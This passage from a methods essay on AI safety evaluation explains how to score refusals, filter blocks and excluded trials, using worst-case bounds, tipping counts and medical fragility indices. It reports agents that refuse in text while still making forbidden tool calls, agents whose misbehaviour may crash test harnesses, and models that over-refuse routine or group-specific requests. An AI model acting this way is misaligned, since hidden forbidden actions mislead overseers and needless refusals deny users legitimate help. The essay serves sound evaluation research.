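The principal stratum strategy estimates the pass rate on tasks the system *would* attempt, whereas dropping refusals gives the pass rate on tasks it *did* attempt on a particular run. The difference matters when a system's refusals vary between runs, and even more when an evaluator compares two systems that refuse different tasks. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, faced the second situation in April 2026 when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 64.7% on a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens and refused only 0.1% of the questions.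 Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. A fair comparison of two models would use only questions that both would answer.

### Refusals by the model, the filter and the judge

The tested model may decline a task, or the provider's safety filter may block the request before the model can respond. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, counted these two outcomes separately. They ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%.

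All 44% count as refusals if the claim is about the product. If it is about the model alone, the 40% blocked by the filter are missing data, and the model's own refusal rate without the filter could have been anywhere from 4% to 44%. Filters can also change while the model stays the same. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

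Researchers can't always tell from outside whether a refusal came from the model or from the system used to access it. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often 19 frontier models refuse biology prompts. The odds of refusal were 21 times higher through Anthropic's API, and 99.8% of the strict refusals there had the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to the access path rather than the model's weights.

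A refusal by the judge is simpler to classify, because the tested model has already responded and only the verdict is missing. The judge's refusal counts as missing data under any estimand that uses the response, even in a test where a refusal by the tested model would be a pass.

### Harmful requests

In a test of harmful requests, a refusal is the desired result. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes a test with thousands of queries that show clear criminal intent, and its main metric is the share that the model answered. Leaving refusals out would make such a test useless. If a model refused 980 of 1,000 requests and complied with 20, only the 20 failures would remain.

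Crashes and missing verdicts are still missing data, and in the worst case the model complied in every such trial. A request blocked by a filter counts as a pass for the product, but in the worst case the model alone would have complied. Comparing product results with model-only results is therefore unfair. On a set of prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse, the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused less often than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's figure included its safety classifiers, while OpenAI had turned off the biological filter for the GPT-5.5 test. SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed.

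A model can also pass this kind of test by refusing everything, so evaluators often add legitimate requests. Refusing one of these is normally the bad result, so the worst case for a missing trial is that the system would have refused. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusal rates on their routine and hazardous tasks rose together across configurations (a correlation of 0.91), and that most configurations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. They caution that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different limits. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 ranked first at distinguishing the tiers of risk but seventh by overall refusal rate.

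### Dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a system *can* do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks completed, so a low score is reassuring. For a safety pass rate, a trial passes if the system lacks the ability. A refusal hides whether the system has the ability, and if the evaluator scores it as zero, a system that refused looks the same as one that tried and failed. In the worst case, the system would have succeeded at every task it refused.

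*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three biology tasks, ten times each. One was about evading the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at it, so their results on it are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%. The paper reports "refusal-corrected" accuracy and marks results as low-confidence if a model refused at least half of the attempts, with a stronger mark at 90%. The marks are a sensible warning, but correcting for refusals this way still assumes that the refused attempts would have gone like the others.

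A refusal can also contain part of the answer. SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at the same screening task but typically still submitted a partially correct answer. In a set of protein-design tasks, it declined one request in every run but then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score drops all such runs, including any points they earned, so the raw score is better evidence here of what the model can do.

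ICH is wary of hypothetical estimands in medicine when nobody can explain how the hypothetical would come about. That worry is weaker here because SecureBio could sometimes weaken refusals just by rewording a prompt. Developers can also create the hypothetical condition by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 5's ability to run influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, which the fully trained version's refusals alone couldn't have shown.

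Results with and without safeguards can both be worth reporting. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but with safeguards the two performed about equally.

### Agent conduct

Conduct tests check whether an agent respects limits while it works, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. An agent that refuses to deal with the customer at all breaks no rule, so a scorer that looks only for violations will pass it, but the evaluator learns nothing about how the agent would handle a refund. In the worst case, the agent would have broken a rule in every task it refused.

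Whether refusals count as safe results can greatly change a pass rate. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in settings such as pharmacy and finance, then tried to get them to misuse those tools. A trial counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of trials and the other five models in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of trials. If it had made a forbidden call in each of those, its pass rate would have been about 6%.

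Each of the six models was safe in only 11–24% of the trials in which it called at least one tool. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the models are similarly unsafe once they engage with tools. But this comparison has the principal stratum problem, because Claude's trials with tool calls may be mostly the ones in which it failed to recognise the manipulation, while DeepSeek used tools in 93% of its trials. Avoiding the tools may also have been the right response to a malicious request. The 80% is a fair measure of how often Claude avoided forbidden actions in this test, but not of how carefully it would use tools on a task it accepted.

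An agent can refuse a request in its text and still make a forbidden tool call. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the released data and found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of those, the model visibly refused the request. A scorer that read only the text would have passed all 1,002. Cartagena and Teixeira had already made the combination of a refusal and a forbidden call their headline measure, though Masters and colleagues present their analysis as new. Cartagena and Teixeira found the combination in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 text refusals when the system prompt encouraged tool use, and in only 7.2% of Claude's.

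The 20.6% needs careful reading because the text score comes from the final message, after all the tool calls. A model may have fetched private records and only then declined to share them. The rule for forbidden calls also flagged 3.8% of trials with legitimate requests overall, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so some of the 1,002 may be false alarms. Still, an agent that opens records it shouldn't has broken the rule even if it doesn't share them. Evaluators should check what an agent did before they record its refusal as a pass or drop the trial.

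### Bias audits

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, and refusing one group more often is a difference in treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when auditors remove refusals before scoring. They wrote 60 prompts about Americans or North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Running two versions of each prompt on three small models gave 360 responses. Another 360 responses came from prompts that asked what action to take, for example over housing assistance.

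They confirmed 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Set | Refused, North Korean prompts | Refused, American prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Recommended actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

In the second set, a content audit of Llama would therefore compare 2 responses about North Koreans with 27 about Americans.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored everything with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language-model judges. None of them detected the disparity in refusals. One word list had given North Korean prompts 2.16 times the bias score of American ones in the first set, and adding the refusals lowered this to 1.95. The ratio from the Llama judge fell from 2.38 to 2.03. Both instruments mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that the model refused more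 often appeared better treated. The ratio from the other word list, HurtLex, rose from 0.79 to 1.18, but only because the list contains the word "can" and the software split "I can't" into "can" and "t". Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

Each instrument judges one response at a time, so it can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another. This was true even of the Llama judge, which flagged 17 refusals and identified the refusal itself as the harm in 10 of them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers. They also suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

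The evidence comes from one small model, which might refuse North Korean prompts because of sanctions rather than prejudice. But it does show that a small flaw in counting refusals can change the result considerably. In the second set, 20 of the refusals of North Korean prompts used a curly apostrophe in "can't". A filter that looked only for straight apostrophes missed them, which lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

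If a bias audit's conclusion is that two groups get equal treatment, the worst case is to count one group's refused prompts as biased answers and the other's as unbiased, whichever way makes the gap larger. Counting every refusal as a fail might not give the largest gap.

### The case for filtering refusals

Evaluators have good reason to keep refusals away from a scorer that measures bias in text, but they can still count them as a separate outcome. Such a scorer has little to measure in "I can't assist with that", and the HurtLex result shows how it can return noise. Kashif and colleagues accept this argument for removing refusals before scoring.

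Filtering out refusals also does little harm when they are rare. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, found refusal rates between 0% and 0.44% for four models on open-ended questions. Removing 0.44% of trials can change a pass rate by at most 0.44 percentage points. However, GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and none in English. Evaluators therefore need to count refusals before concluding that they don't matter, and count them by group if the report compares groups.

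A stronger argument is that a refusal may reflect the provider's policy and have little to do with the model's ability. *HealMed* cautions against reading differences in refusal rates purely as differences in capability. Someone measuring a model's medical knowledge therefore has reason not to mark a filtered question as wrong. But this makes the estimand hypothetical, and the filtered questions become missing data. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered. ICH considers the equivalent assumption about patients who stop treatment often implausible, and asks for a sensitivity analysis when their later outcomes are missing.

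Filtering out refusals is reasonable when the report gives the refusal rate and presents the result as a rate among answered tasks, as SimpleQA does with accuracy given attempted. If the report uses the filtered rate as an estimate for all tasks, it also has to show how much results on the refused tasks could have differed from those on the answered tasks without changing the conclusion.

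## How many excluded trials would have to be failures?

The simplest way to see how much the excluded trials matter is to assign each one a hypothetical verdict, recompute the pass rate, and find the smallest number of fails that changes the conclusion. This requires only the number of passes s, scored trials n and excluded trials m, plus the threshold τ, and it assumes nothing about why the trials are missing. The evaluator has to choose the estimand first, because if refusals count as passes or as fails, they already have a verdict and aren't part of m.

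### Worst-case bounds

If every excluded trial would have failed, the N trials contain s passes. If every one would have passed, they contain s + m. The full pass rate must therefore lie between two values:

$$\frac{s}{N} \;\le\; \text{full pass rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+m}{N}$$

In the running example (500 trials, 40 excluded, 451 passes among 460 scored), these worst-case bounds are 90.2% (451/500) and 98.2% (491/500). Economists call them Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who studied what researchers can conclude from incomplete data without making assumptions about the missing values.

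The bounds are m/N apart, which is the share of trials excluded (8 points here). A larger evaluation with the same share of exclusions has the same gap between its bounds.

### The tipping count

Now suppose that k of the excluded trials would have failed and the other m − k would have passed. The full pass rate is then (s + m − k)/N. The tipping count is the smallest whole number k that brings this below τ, which means the smallest k that satisfies

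$$k > s + m - \tau N$$

For a 95% threshold, the right-hand side is 451 + 40 − 475 = 16, so the tipping count is 17 of the 40. With 16 failures the rate would be exactly 95%, which is consistent with a claim of "at least 95%" but not with "above 95%". For a 98% threshold, the right-hand side is 1, so the tipping count is 2.

If the excluded trials failed as often as the scored ones (9 in 460), about 0.8 of the 40 would fail. Seventeen fails would be about 22 times as many, a comparison that the tipping odds ratio makes more precise. Two fails would not be unusual, because completely random exclusions would include two or more about 18% of the time. The 98% claim is therefore shaky even if nothing suspicious happened.

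For a 90% threshold, the formula gives 42 failures, but only 40 trials were excluded. If s/N is already at or above τ, no pattern of outcomes among the excluded trials can overturn the claim, and an evaluator can write "none". Software for a related index in medicine, described in *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, returns "not available" when no permitted change would alter the result.

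### When a report doesn't state m

Readers who don't know m can still work out how many dropped fails it would take to overturn the claim. The undisclosed-exclusion count is the smallest m that makes s/(n + m) fall below τ:

$$m > \frac{s}{\tau} - n$$

If 451 of 460 scored trials passed, 15 excluded trials would have to be failures to bring the pass rate below 95% (451/475 is 94.9%), and 1 would bring it below 98% (451/461 is 97.8%).

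The undisclosed-exclusion count for 95% is 15, lower than the tipping count of 17, because it adds only fails. The 460 scored trials include 14 more passes than the 437 needed for a 95% pass rate. Each added fail raises the number of passes needed by 0.95, so 15 fails use up the surplus. The tipping count adds back all 40 known exclusions and treats those that don't fail as passes. Each of those passes adds 0.05 to the surplus, so it takes 17 fails to bring the rate below 95%.

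The undisclosed-exclusion count is therefore never higher than the tipping count. If the evaluator dropped 14 trials or fewer, the 95% claim holds no matter how those trials would have gone.

If the evaluator dropped more trials, the number of failures needed is harder to interpret without the total number dropped. It would be strange for all 15 of 15 dropped trials to be failures. But if the evaluator had dropped 200 trials, a failure rate of only 12.5% among them (25 failures) would be enough to overturn the reported pass rate.

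### Ceilings on dangerous success rates

In tests of dangerous capabilities, developers usually want to show that a success rate is *below* some ceiling c. The worst case for an excluded trial is then a success. If the system succeeded in x of the n scored trials, the bounds are x/N and (x + m)/N, and the tipping count is the smallest k for which

$$\frac{x+k}{N} \ge c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \ge cN - x$$

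If the report doesn't state m, the undisclosed-exclusion count is the smallest m for which (x + m)/(n + m) reaches c:

$$m \ge \frac{cn - x}{1-c}$$

Suppose a model completes 6 of 190 scored hacking tasks (3.2%), the evaluator excluded 20 more, and the ceiling is 5%. Five successes among the 20 would bring the rate to 11/210, or 5.2%. A reader who didn't know about the exclusions would calculate that four hidden successes would be enough to exceed the ceiling, since 10/194 is also 5.2%.

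### Confidence limits

Careful safety claims often use a confidence limit instead of the rate itself, for example that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The method is the same, except that the evaluator recomputes the limit for each k.

Suppose a system has no failures in 300 scored trials, and another 10 trials were excluded. For the scored trials, the exact one-sided upper limit is the failure rate p at which 300 passes in a row would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, just under the 1% ceiling. If all 10 excluded trials would have passed, including them lowers the limit to 0.96%. If one would have failed, the limit rises to about 1.5%, which overturns the claim. If the claim had been only that the observed failure rate was at most 1%, overturning it would have taken four failures.

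For the Wilson interval, which the first section used for the running example, there is a shortcut. The lower limit falls below τ exactly when the number of passes is less than

$$\tau N + z\sqrt{N\tau(1-\tau)}$$

With N = 500, τ = 95% and z = 1.96, the threshold is 484.6 passes. The 500 trials have at most 491 passes, so seven failures among the 40 excluded trials would leave at most 484 and put the lower limit below 95%. The tipping count is 7 for the lower limit, compared with 17 for the rate.

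| Threshold | Tipping count for the rate (of 40) | Undisclosed-exclusion count for the rate | Tipping count for the Wilson lower limit (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 42 | 28 |
| 95% | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| 97% | 7 | 5 | Claim already fails |
| 98% | 2 | 1 | Claim already fails |

In the last two rows the lower limit from the scored trials alone, 96.3%, is already below the threshold.

### Rankings

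Exclusions can also change which of two systems has the higher pass rate. Suppose system A passes 461 of 480 scored trials (96.0%) with 20 excluded, and system B passes 475 of 500 (95.0%) with none excluded. If k of A's excluded trials would have failed, A would have 481 − k passes out of 500, which is fewer than B's 475 if k is at least 7.

If B also has excluded trials, the worst case for A's lead is that all of A's would have failed and all of B's would have passed. Suppose B had instead passed 465 of 490 scored trials, with 10 excluded. A's tipping count would then be 7 if all of B's excluded trials would have passed, and 17 if they would all have failed. The evaluator should report both numbers, or at least the lower one.

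### Tasks that must pass every time

Some evaluations run each task several times and count it as passed only if every attempt passes. This suits safety tests in which one bad outcome is serious, but it makes the pass rate much more sensitive to exclusions. A task with a recorded failure has failed regardless of any missing attempts, but a task with four passes and one missing attempt is undecided and would fail if the missing attempt were a failure.

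Suppose the 500 trials of the running example are five attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 9 failures are spread over 6 tasks, and the 40 exclusions over 30 tasks, 2 of which have already failed. This leaves 28 undecided tasks and 66 with five passes. The share of tasks passed is therefore between 66% and 94%, a range of 28 points from the same 8% of missing trials.

A harness that ignores missing attempts would report 94%. Under this scoring rule, ignoring them always gives the highest possible rate, so the reported rate can be too high but never too low.

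With a 90% threshold, five failures are enough if they fall in five different undecided tasks. If all five fell in one task, only that task would fail. The tipping count is still 5 because it is the smallest number that *could* overturn the claim, but an evaluator should report how the missing attempts are distributed across tasks.

### The fragility index in medicine

Medical statisticians have long used similar calculations, called tipping-point analysis, to check whether a study's result would hold if the patients who dropped out had done badly. A typical clinical trial compares a treatment group with a control group and reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

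The fragility index is a well-known measure related to these methods. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, defined it as the smallest number of patients whose outcome would have to change from no event to an event to make a significant result nonsignificant. In one of their examples, 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 control patients have a heart attack, which gives a p-value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the treatment group raises the p-value to 0.06, so the index is 1.

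They calculated the index for 399 studies in leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter had an index of 3 or less. One study with an index of 1 had found that magnesium reduced deaths among 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. A later study with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

Walsh and colleagues also compared the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, meaning those whose outcome nobody recorded. In 53% of the studies that clearly reported this number, it was larger than the index. Many later reviews made the same comparison and concluded that the missing patients could have reversed the results.

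That conclusion doesn't follow, because the index changes the outcomes of patients who stayed in the study, whereas finding a lost patient adds someone to it. In an example from Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, 40 of 50 treated patients and 26 of 50 control patients do well, which gives a p-value of 0.006 and a fragility index of 4. Adding four lost patients with the most damaging outcomes, two in each group, raises the p-value only to 0.023, and it takes eight for the result to lose statistical significance.

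For pass rates, the gap between changed verdicts and added fails depends on the threshold τ. Changing a scored pass to a fail reduces the surplus by one pass, while adding a fail reduces it by only τ. At a 95% threshold these are nearly equal, and in the running example it would take 15 changed verdicts to overturn the result, the same as the undisclosed-exclusion count. At a 50% threshold it takes about twice as many added fails as changed verdicts.

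Baer, Fremes and colleagues (2021), in *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up*, designed a version for missing patients that leaves the observed outcomes alone. It first gives the lost patients their most likely outcomes, based on the observed ones, and then counts how many of these would have to be different to reverse the result. They applied it to three studies of heart surgery:

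- A study of bypass surgery with and without a heart-lung machine had no outcome for 33 of about 2,400 patients. The difference between the groups was not significant, and no combination of missing outcomes could have made it so.
- A comparison of stents with bypass surgery lost 159 patients. The most likely outcomes were 14 events among the 64 lost stent patients and 19 among the 95 lost surgery patients. Changing 12 outcomes would have produced a significant difference.
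- In a study of blood pressure during surgery, routine follow-up missed 56 of 248 patients. The p-value was 0.071, but filling in the most likely outcomes lowered it to 0.041, so the index was 0.

The index of 0 comes partly from the larger sample, since filling in 56 outcomes makes the study look as if it had observed 56 more patients. An evaluator who fills in missing verdicts at the observed pass rate and then publishes the narrower confidence interval makes the same mistake. Filling in verdicts to calculate a tipping count is different, because the recomputed limit is only what the evaluator would have published had those verdicts been real.

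When the pass rate is near 100%, the index of Baer and colleagues is nearly the same as the tipping count, because the most likely number of failures among the excluded trials is close to zero. The two differ more at lower pass rates. If 80% of scored trials pass, we would expect about 8 of 40 excluded trials to fail anyway, and only failures beyond those 8 suggest that the excluded trials were unusual.

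### The LOST-IT review

*Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (Akl, Briel and colleagues, 2012), known as the LOST-IT review, examined how often missing patients could affect a trial's result. It covered 235 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals between 2005 and 2007. Each had reported a significant effect on an outcome that patients care about, such as death.

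Of the studies, 31 (13%) didn't report whether they lost any patients, and another 191 lost some. Among those 191, the median loss was 6%, and the median study lost about one patient for every four who had the event of interest. The same ratio is useful for safety evaluations, where even a small share of excluded trials can outnumber the fails. The running example excluded 8% of its trials, which is more than four exclusions for every recorded fail.

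Akl and colleagues then recalculated, under different assumptions, the results of the 160 studies that had losses and were still significant in a simple analysis of the observed patients.

| Assumption about lost patients | Studies that lose significance |
|---|---|
| Best case: events only in the control group | 0% |
| No lost patient had the event | 9% |
| Every lost patient had the event | 17% |
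| Worst case: events only in the treatment group | 58% |

The 9% comes from the results section. The abstract gives 19% for the same assumption.

They also tried milder assumptions about how often lost patients had the event. If lost patients had it twice as often as observed patients in the treatment group, and equally often in the control group, 15% of the studies lost significance. If they had it five times as often in the treatment group, with the same assumption for the control group, 33% did. They chose five as the maximum because it was the highest ratio in the literature, from a study that traced patients who had left HIV treatment programmes in Africa.

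A later review, *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials*, covered 117 studies from 2014 to 2018 and found a smaller problem. The median loss to follow-up was 2%, and between 2% and 16% of the studies lost significance, depending on the assumption used. The 16% came from assuming a factor of 3 in the treatment group, compared with 26% in LOST-IT under the same assumption.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

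Akl and colleagues call the worst case "extreme and generally unrealistic", and the gap between 58% and 33% shows how much it can exaggerate. Spineli, Kalyvas and Papadimitropoulou (2021), in *How robust are findings of pairwise and network meta-analysis*, cite similar evidence from reviews that combine many studies, where implausible assumptions about missing patients led to contradictory conclusions and plausible ones changed the results much less. If evaluators had to count every crashed trial as a failure, a few broken containers could overturn almost any claim of 99% safety.

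Some of this criticism applies less to a single pass rate. The worst case in LOST-IT requires every lost patient in one group to have had the event and no lost patient in the other. The worst case for a pass rate requires only that trials go missing *because* something went wrong, which can happen when an agent damages its own test environment. Still, it seems unlikely that all 40 excluded trials would fail when only 2% of the scored ones did.

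The tipping count is useful here because it doesn't assume that every excluded trial failed. The evaluator still has to judge whether 17 failures out of 40 is plausible, unless the claim holds even in that worst case.

Evaluators can also narrow the bounds using what they know about each exclusion. Akl and colleagues point out that patients who moved away probably did better than those who left because they weren't improving, and that studies of methods to quit smoking generally count missing people as still smoking. If a power cut caused 25 of the 40 exclusions and the agents' own actions caused the other 15, the evaluator could assume that the 25 would have passed at the usual 98% and count all 15 as fails. The full pass rate would then be about 95.1%, so the 95% claim would narrowly hold. This is more informative than a lower bound of 90.2%, but it depends on the evaluator classifying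 the causes correctly.

### Do the counts only restate the sample size and p-value?

Gelman (2017), in *Fragility index is too fragile*, agreed that the fragility index seemed clever but called it "built on a foundation of sand". The most detailed objection is that the index contains no new information. Palmer (2022), in *Randomised Controlled Trials*, simulated nine kinds of clinical trial 1,000 times each, all with sound methods and an effective treatment. The p-value, number of patients, effect size and control-group death rate together predicted the index almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). A low index therefore didn't mean that a trial was badly run.

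Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, add that small studies get a low index even when the treatment works very well. One study of surgery before birth found a ten-fold difference in the risk of death but had an index of only 3. Studies with the same index can also differ in the strength of their evidence, as those they reviewed with an index of 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039.

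Supporters concede much of this. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, write that the index and the p-value rest on largely the same concept. But Baer and colleagues argue that the objection doesn't apply to their version for lost patients, because it uses information that the p-value doesn't contain. The same is true of tipping counts. Two evaluations with 451 passes in 460 scored trials have the same standard error, but 10 excluded trials couldn't overturn a 95% claim, while 40 could.

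Sample size does affect the raw count. If the running example were ten times larger, the tipping count would be 161 of 400 instead of 17 of 40. In both cases a little over 40% of the excluded trials would have to fail, so the larger count doesn't make the claim ten times as robust. Reports should therefore always give m alongside a tipping count.

Another problem, according to Alexander and colleagues, is that the fragility index relies on the most extreme cases. In the 2000 US presidential election, 538 more votes for Al Gore would have changed the result, but only if they came from Florida. A random group of eligible voters would need about 30,000 people to be more likely than not to include 538 Florida non-voters. Alexander and colleagues propose a count based on typical groups, which is the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups could reverse the result.

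The tipping count for a simple pass rate doesn't have this problem, because failures in any 17 of the 40 excluded trials would overturn the result. The problem could arise when tasks must pass every time, because the failures then have to be in different tasks. In the earlier example, suppose 19 of the 28 undecided tasks have one missing attempt and 9 have two. About 57% of the possible sets of five missing attempts would then overturn the claim if all five failed, so the count is 5 even by this stricter standard.

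A count tied to a threshold also doesn't show changes that fail to cross it. Spineli and colleagues re-analysed 142 meta-analyses under 24 alternative assumptions about missing patients and measured how far the estimates and their uncertainty moved. They found that 59% failed to show robustness, compared with 39% under the usual standards, which rely on statistical significance. In the running example, the pass rate stays above 90% even if every excluded trial was a failure, but the failure rate across all trials could be anywhere from 1.8% to 9.8%. A report should therefore give these bounds as well as the count.

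## How much more often would excluded trials have to fail?

In the running example, the tipping count for a 95% threshold is 17 of the 40 excluded trials. That many fails would be very surprising if a power cut had caused the exclusions, but easy to believe if the agent's misbehaviour had crashed most of the trials. Several indices, mostly from medical statistics, convert the tipping point into a strength of association between failing and exclusion, which an evaluator can compare with what they know about the harness.

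### The tipping odds ratio

The full pass rate equals the threshold τ when s + mq = τN. Solving for q gives the pass rate of the excluded trials at the tipping point:

$$q^* = \frac{\tau N - s}{m}$$

For a 95% threshold, this pass rate is (475 − 451)/40, or 60%. At that rate, 16 of the 40 excluded trials fail, one fewer than the tipping count.

The odds of failing are the number of fails divided by the number of passes. The tipping odds ratio divides the odds among excluded trials at the tipping point by the odds among scored trials:

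$$\text{tipping odds ratio} = \frac{(1-q^*)/q^*}{(n-s)/s}$$

With a 95% threshold, that is 16/24 divided by 9/451, or about 33.

| Threshold | Pass rate of excluded trials at the tipping point (q*) | Tipping odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Impossible (−2.5%) | None |
| 95% | 60% | 33 |
| 97% | 85% | 8.8 |
| 98% | 97.5% | 1.28 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that excluded and scored trials fail equally often, so the 98% claim depends on the two groups having almost the same failure rate. A lower ratio is also enough to overturn a claim about a confidence limit. The Wilson lower limit for all 500 trials falls to 95% when about 6.4 of the excluded trials fail, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 10 instead of 33.

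The odds ratio is uninformative when no scored trial failed. If all 460 had passed, five failures among the 40 excluded trials would lower the pass rate across all 500 to 99%. The excluded trials would have a failure rate of only 12.5%, but the odds ratio would be infinite because the scored trials' odds of failure are zero. An evaluator can report q* instead, or replace the observed failure rate with its one-sided 95% upper confidence limit (0.65%), which gives a ratio of about 22.

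### Two directions, one ratio

At the tipping point for 95%, the 500 trials split as follows.

| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 16 | 24 |
| Scored | 9 | 451 |

In the table's rows, the odds of failing are 16/24 for excluded trials and 9/451 for scored ones. In its columns, the odds of exclusion are 16/9 for failing trials and 24/451 for passing ones. Both comparisons give the same odds ratio, (16 × 451)/(24 × 9), or about 33. Ratios of percentages differ between the two comparisons. Excluded trials fail 20 times as often as scored ones (40% against 2%), but failing trials are excluded only 13 times as often as passing ones (64% against 5%).

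The tipping odds ratio therefore applies to both models in the first section. It compares the two groups' failure odds in the pattern-mixture model and gives the coefficient γ₁ in the logistic selection model. At the tipping point, γ₁ is −ln 33, or about −3.5, and it is negative because Y = 1 means a pass. The index of local sensitivity to nonignorability (ISNI) uses a straight line to approximate how the estimate changes with γ₁.

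### The informative missingness odds ratio

Researchers who combine the results of many clinical trials have used the same ratio since 2008, when Higgins, White and Wood named it the informative missingness odds ratio (IMOR) in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*. The IMOR is the odds of an event among missing patients divided by the odds among observed patients. In an example from *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* (Mavridis and White, 2019), 40 patients recovered, 20 didn't, and another 40 have missing outcomes. If an expert thinks 10 of the missing patients recovered, the IMOR is 10/30 divided by 40/20, or 1/6.

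An IMOR of 1 gives the same estimate as dropping the missing patients, and values of zero and infinity give the worst-case bounds. Higgins and colleagues chose an odds ratio because it always gives a probability between 0 and 1. If they had used a ratio of failure rates, some values would be impossible. For example, when scored trials fail 2% of the time, a ratio of 60 would mean that excluded trials fail 120% of the time.

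The tipping odds ratio is the IMOR for failing at which the conclusion changes. Medical researchers usually pick some IMORs and calculate the result under each, while finding the tipping odds ratio means starting from the changed conclusion and working backwards to the IMOR.

Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Two of the trials were missing outcomes for 41% and 50% of their patients. When patients with missing outcomes were left out, those on haloperidol were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo. With IMORs of 2 or 1/2 in each group, the estimate ranged from 1.41 to 1.76, so the conclusion held. Spineli and colleagues used values from 1/3 to 3, which they called "stringent yet clinically plausible". They chose these values without consulting clinicians because their data covered too many fields. A more recent meta-analysis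 of fertility treatment, *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, again used 2 and 1/2, this time based on expert opinion.

In the running example, an odds ratio of 2 would lower the full pass rate to 97.9%, 3 would lower it to 97.7%, and 5 to 97.5%. All three rates are well above 95% but below 98%, so the 95% claim would still hold in each case, while the 98% claim would fail.

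But the medical range is a poor guide to safety evaluations, because large odds ratios are more plausible when the event is rare. In the haloperidol trials, 46% of the patients on the drug improved. An odds ratio of 33 would raise that to 97% among missing patients, which is hard to believe. The same ratio would raise a 2% failure rate to 40% among excluded trials, which is quite possible if misbehaviour crashes the harness.

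### Delta adjustment

*Delta adjustment* applies the same idea when researchers have recorded facts about each case. Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, used it to estimate how common HIV was among 34,446 adults in Zambia, 31.8% of whom had no test result. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded facts, using the observed cases.
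2. Add a fixed amount δ to the predicted log odds for each missing case.
3. Fill in the missing outcomes at random from the adjusted probabilities, many times over, and combine the results.

The exponential of δ is an odds ratio comparing missing and observed people with the same recorded characteristics. Leacy and colleagues varied this ratio from 1 to 5. In another analysis, they let it depend on people's self-reported HIV status, since someone who already knows they are positive may have a particular reason to refuse a test.

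*Using Observational Data to Estimate the Effect of Hand Washing*, a study of maternal deaths, instead defines δ as the log odds ratio of data being *observed* when hand washing occurred compared with when it didn't. Because the odds ratio is the same in both directions, this is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

Recorded facts about the excluded trials, such as task length, can greatly change the tipping odds ratio. In the first section's timeout example, all 40 excluded trials were long tasks, so they should be compared with the 60 scored long tasks, of which 5 failed, instead of with all 460 scored trials. For a 95% threshold, the ratio is then 16/24 divided by 5/55, or 7.3. Most of the apparent safety margin in the earlier figure of 33 came from comparing long tasks with short ones. For a 98% threshold, the ratio is 0.28, so the excluded trials would have to fail *less* often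 than the scored long tasks for the claim to hold.

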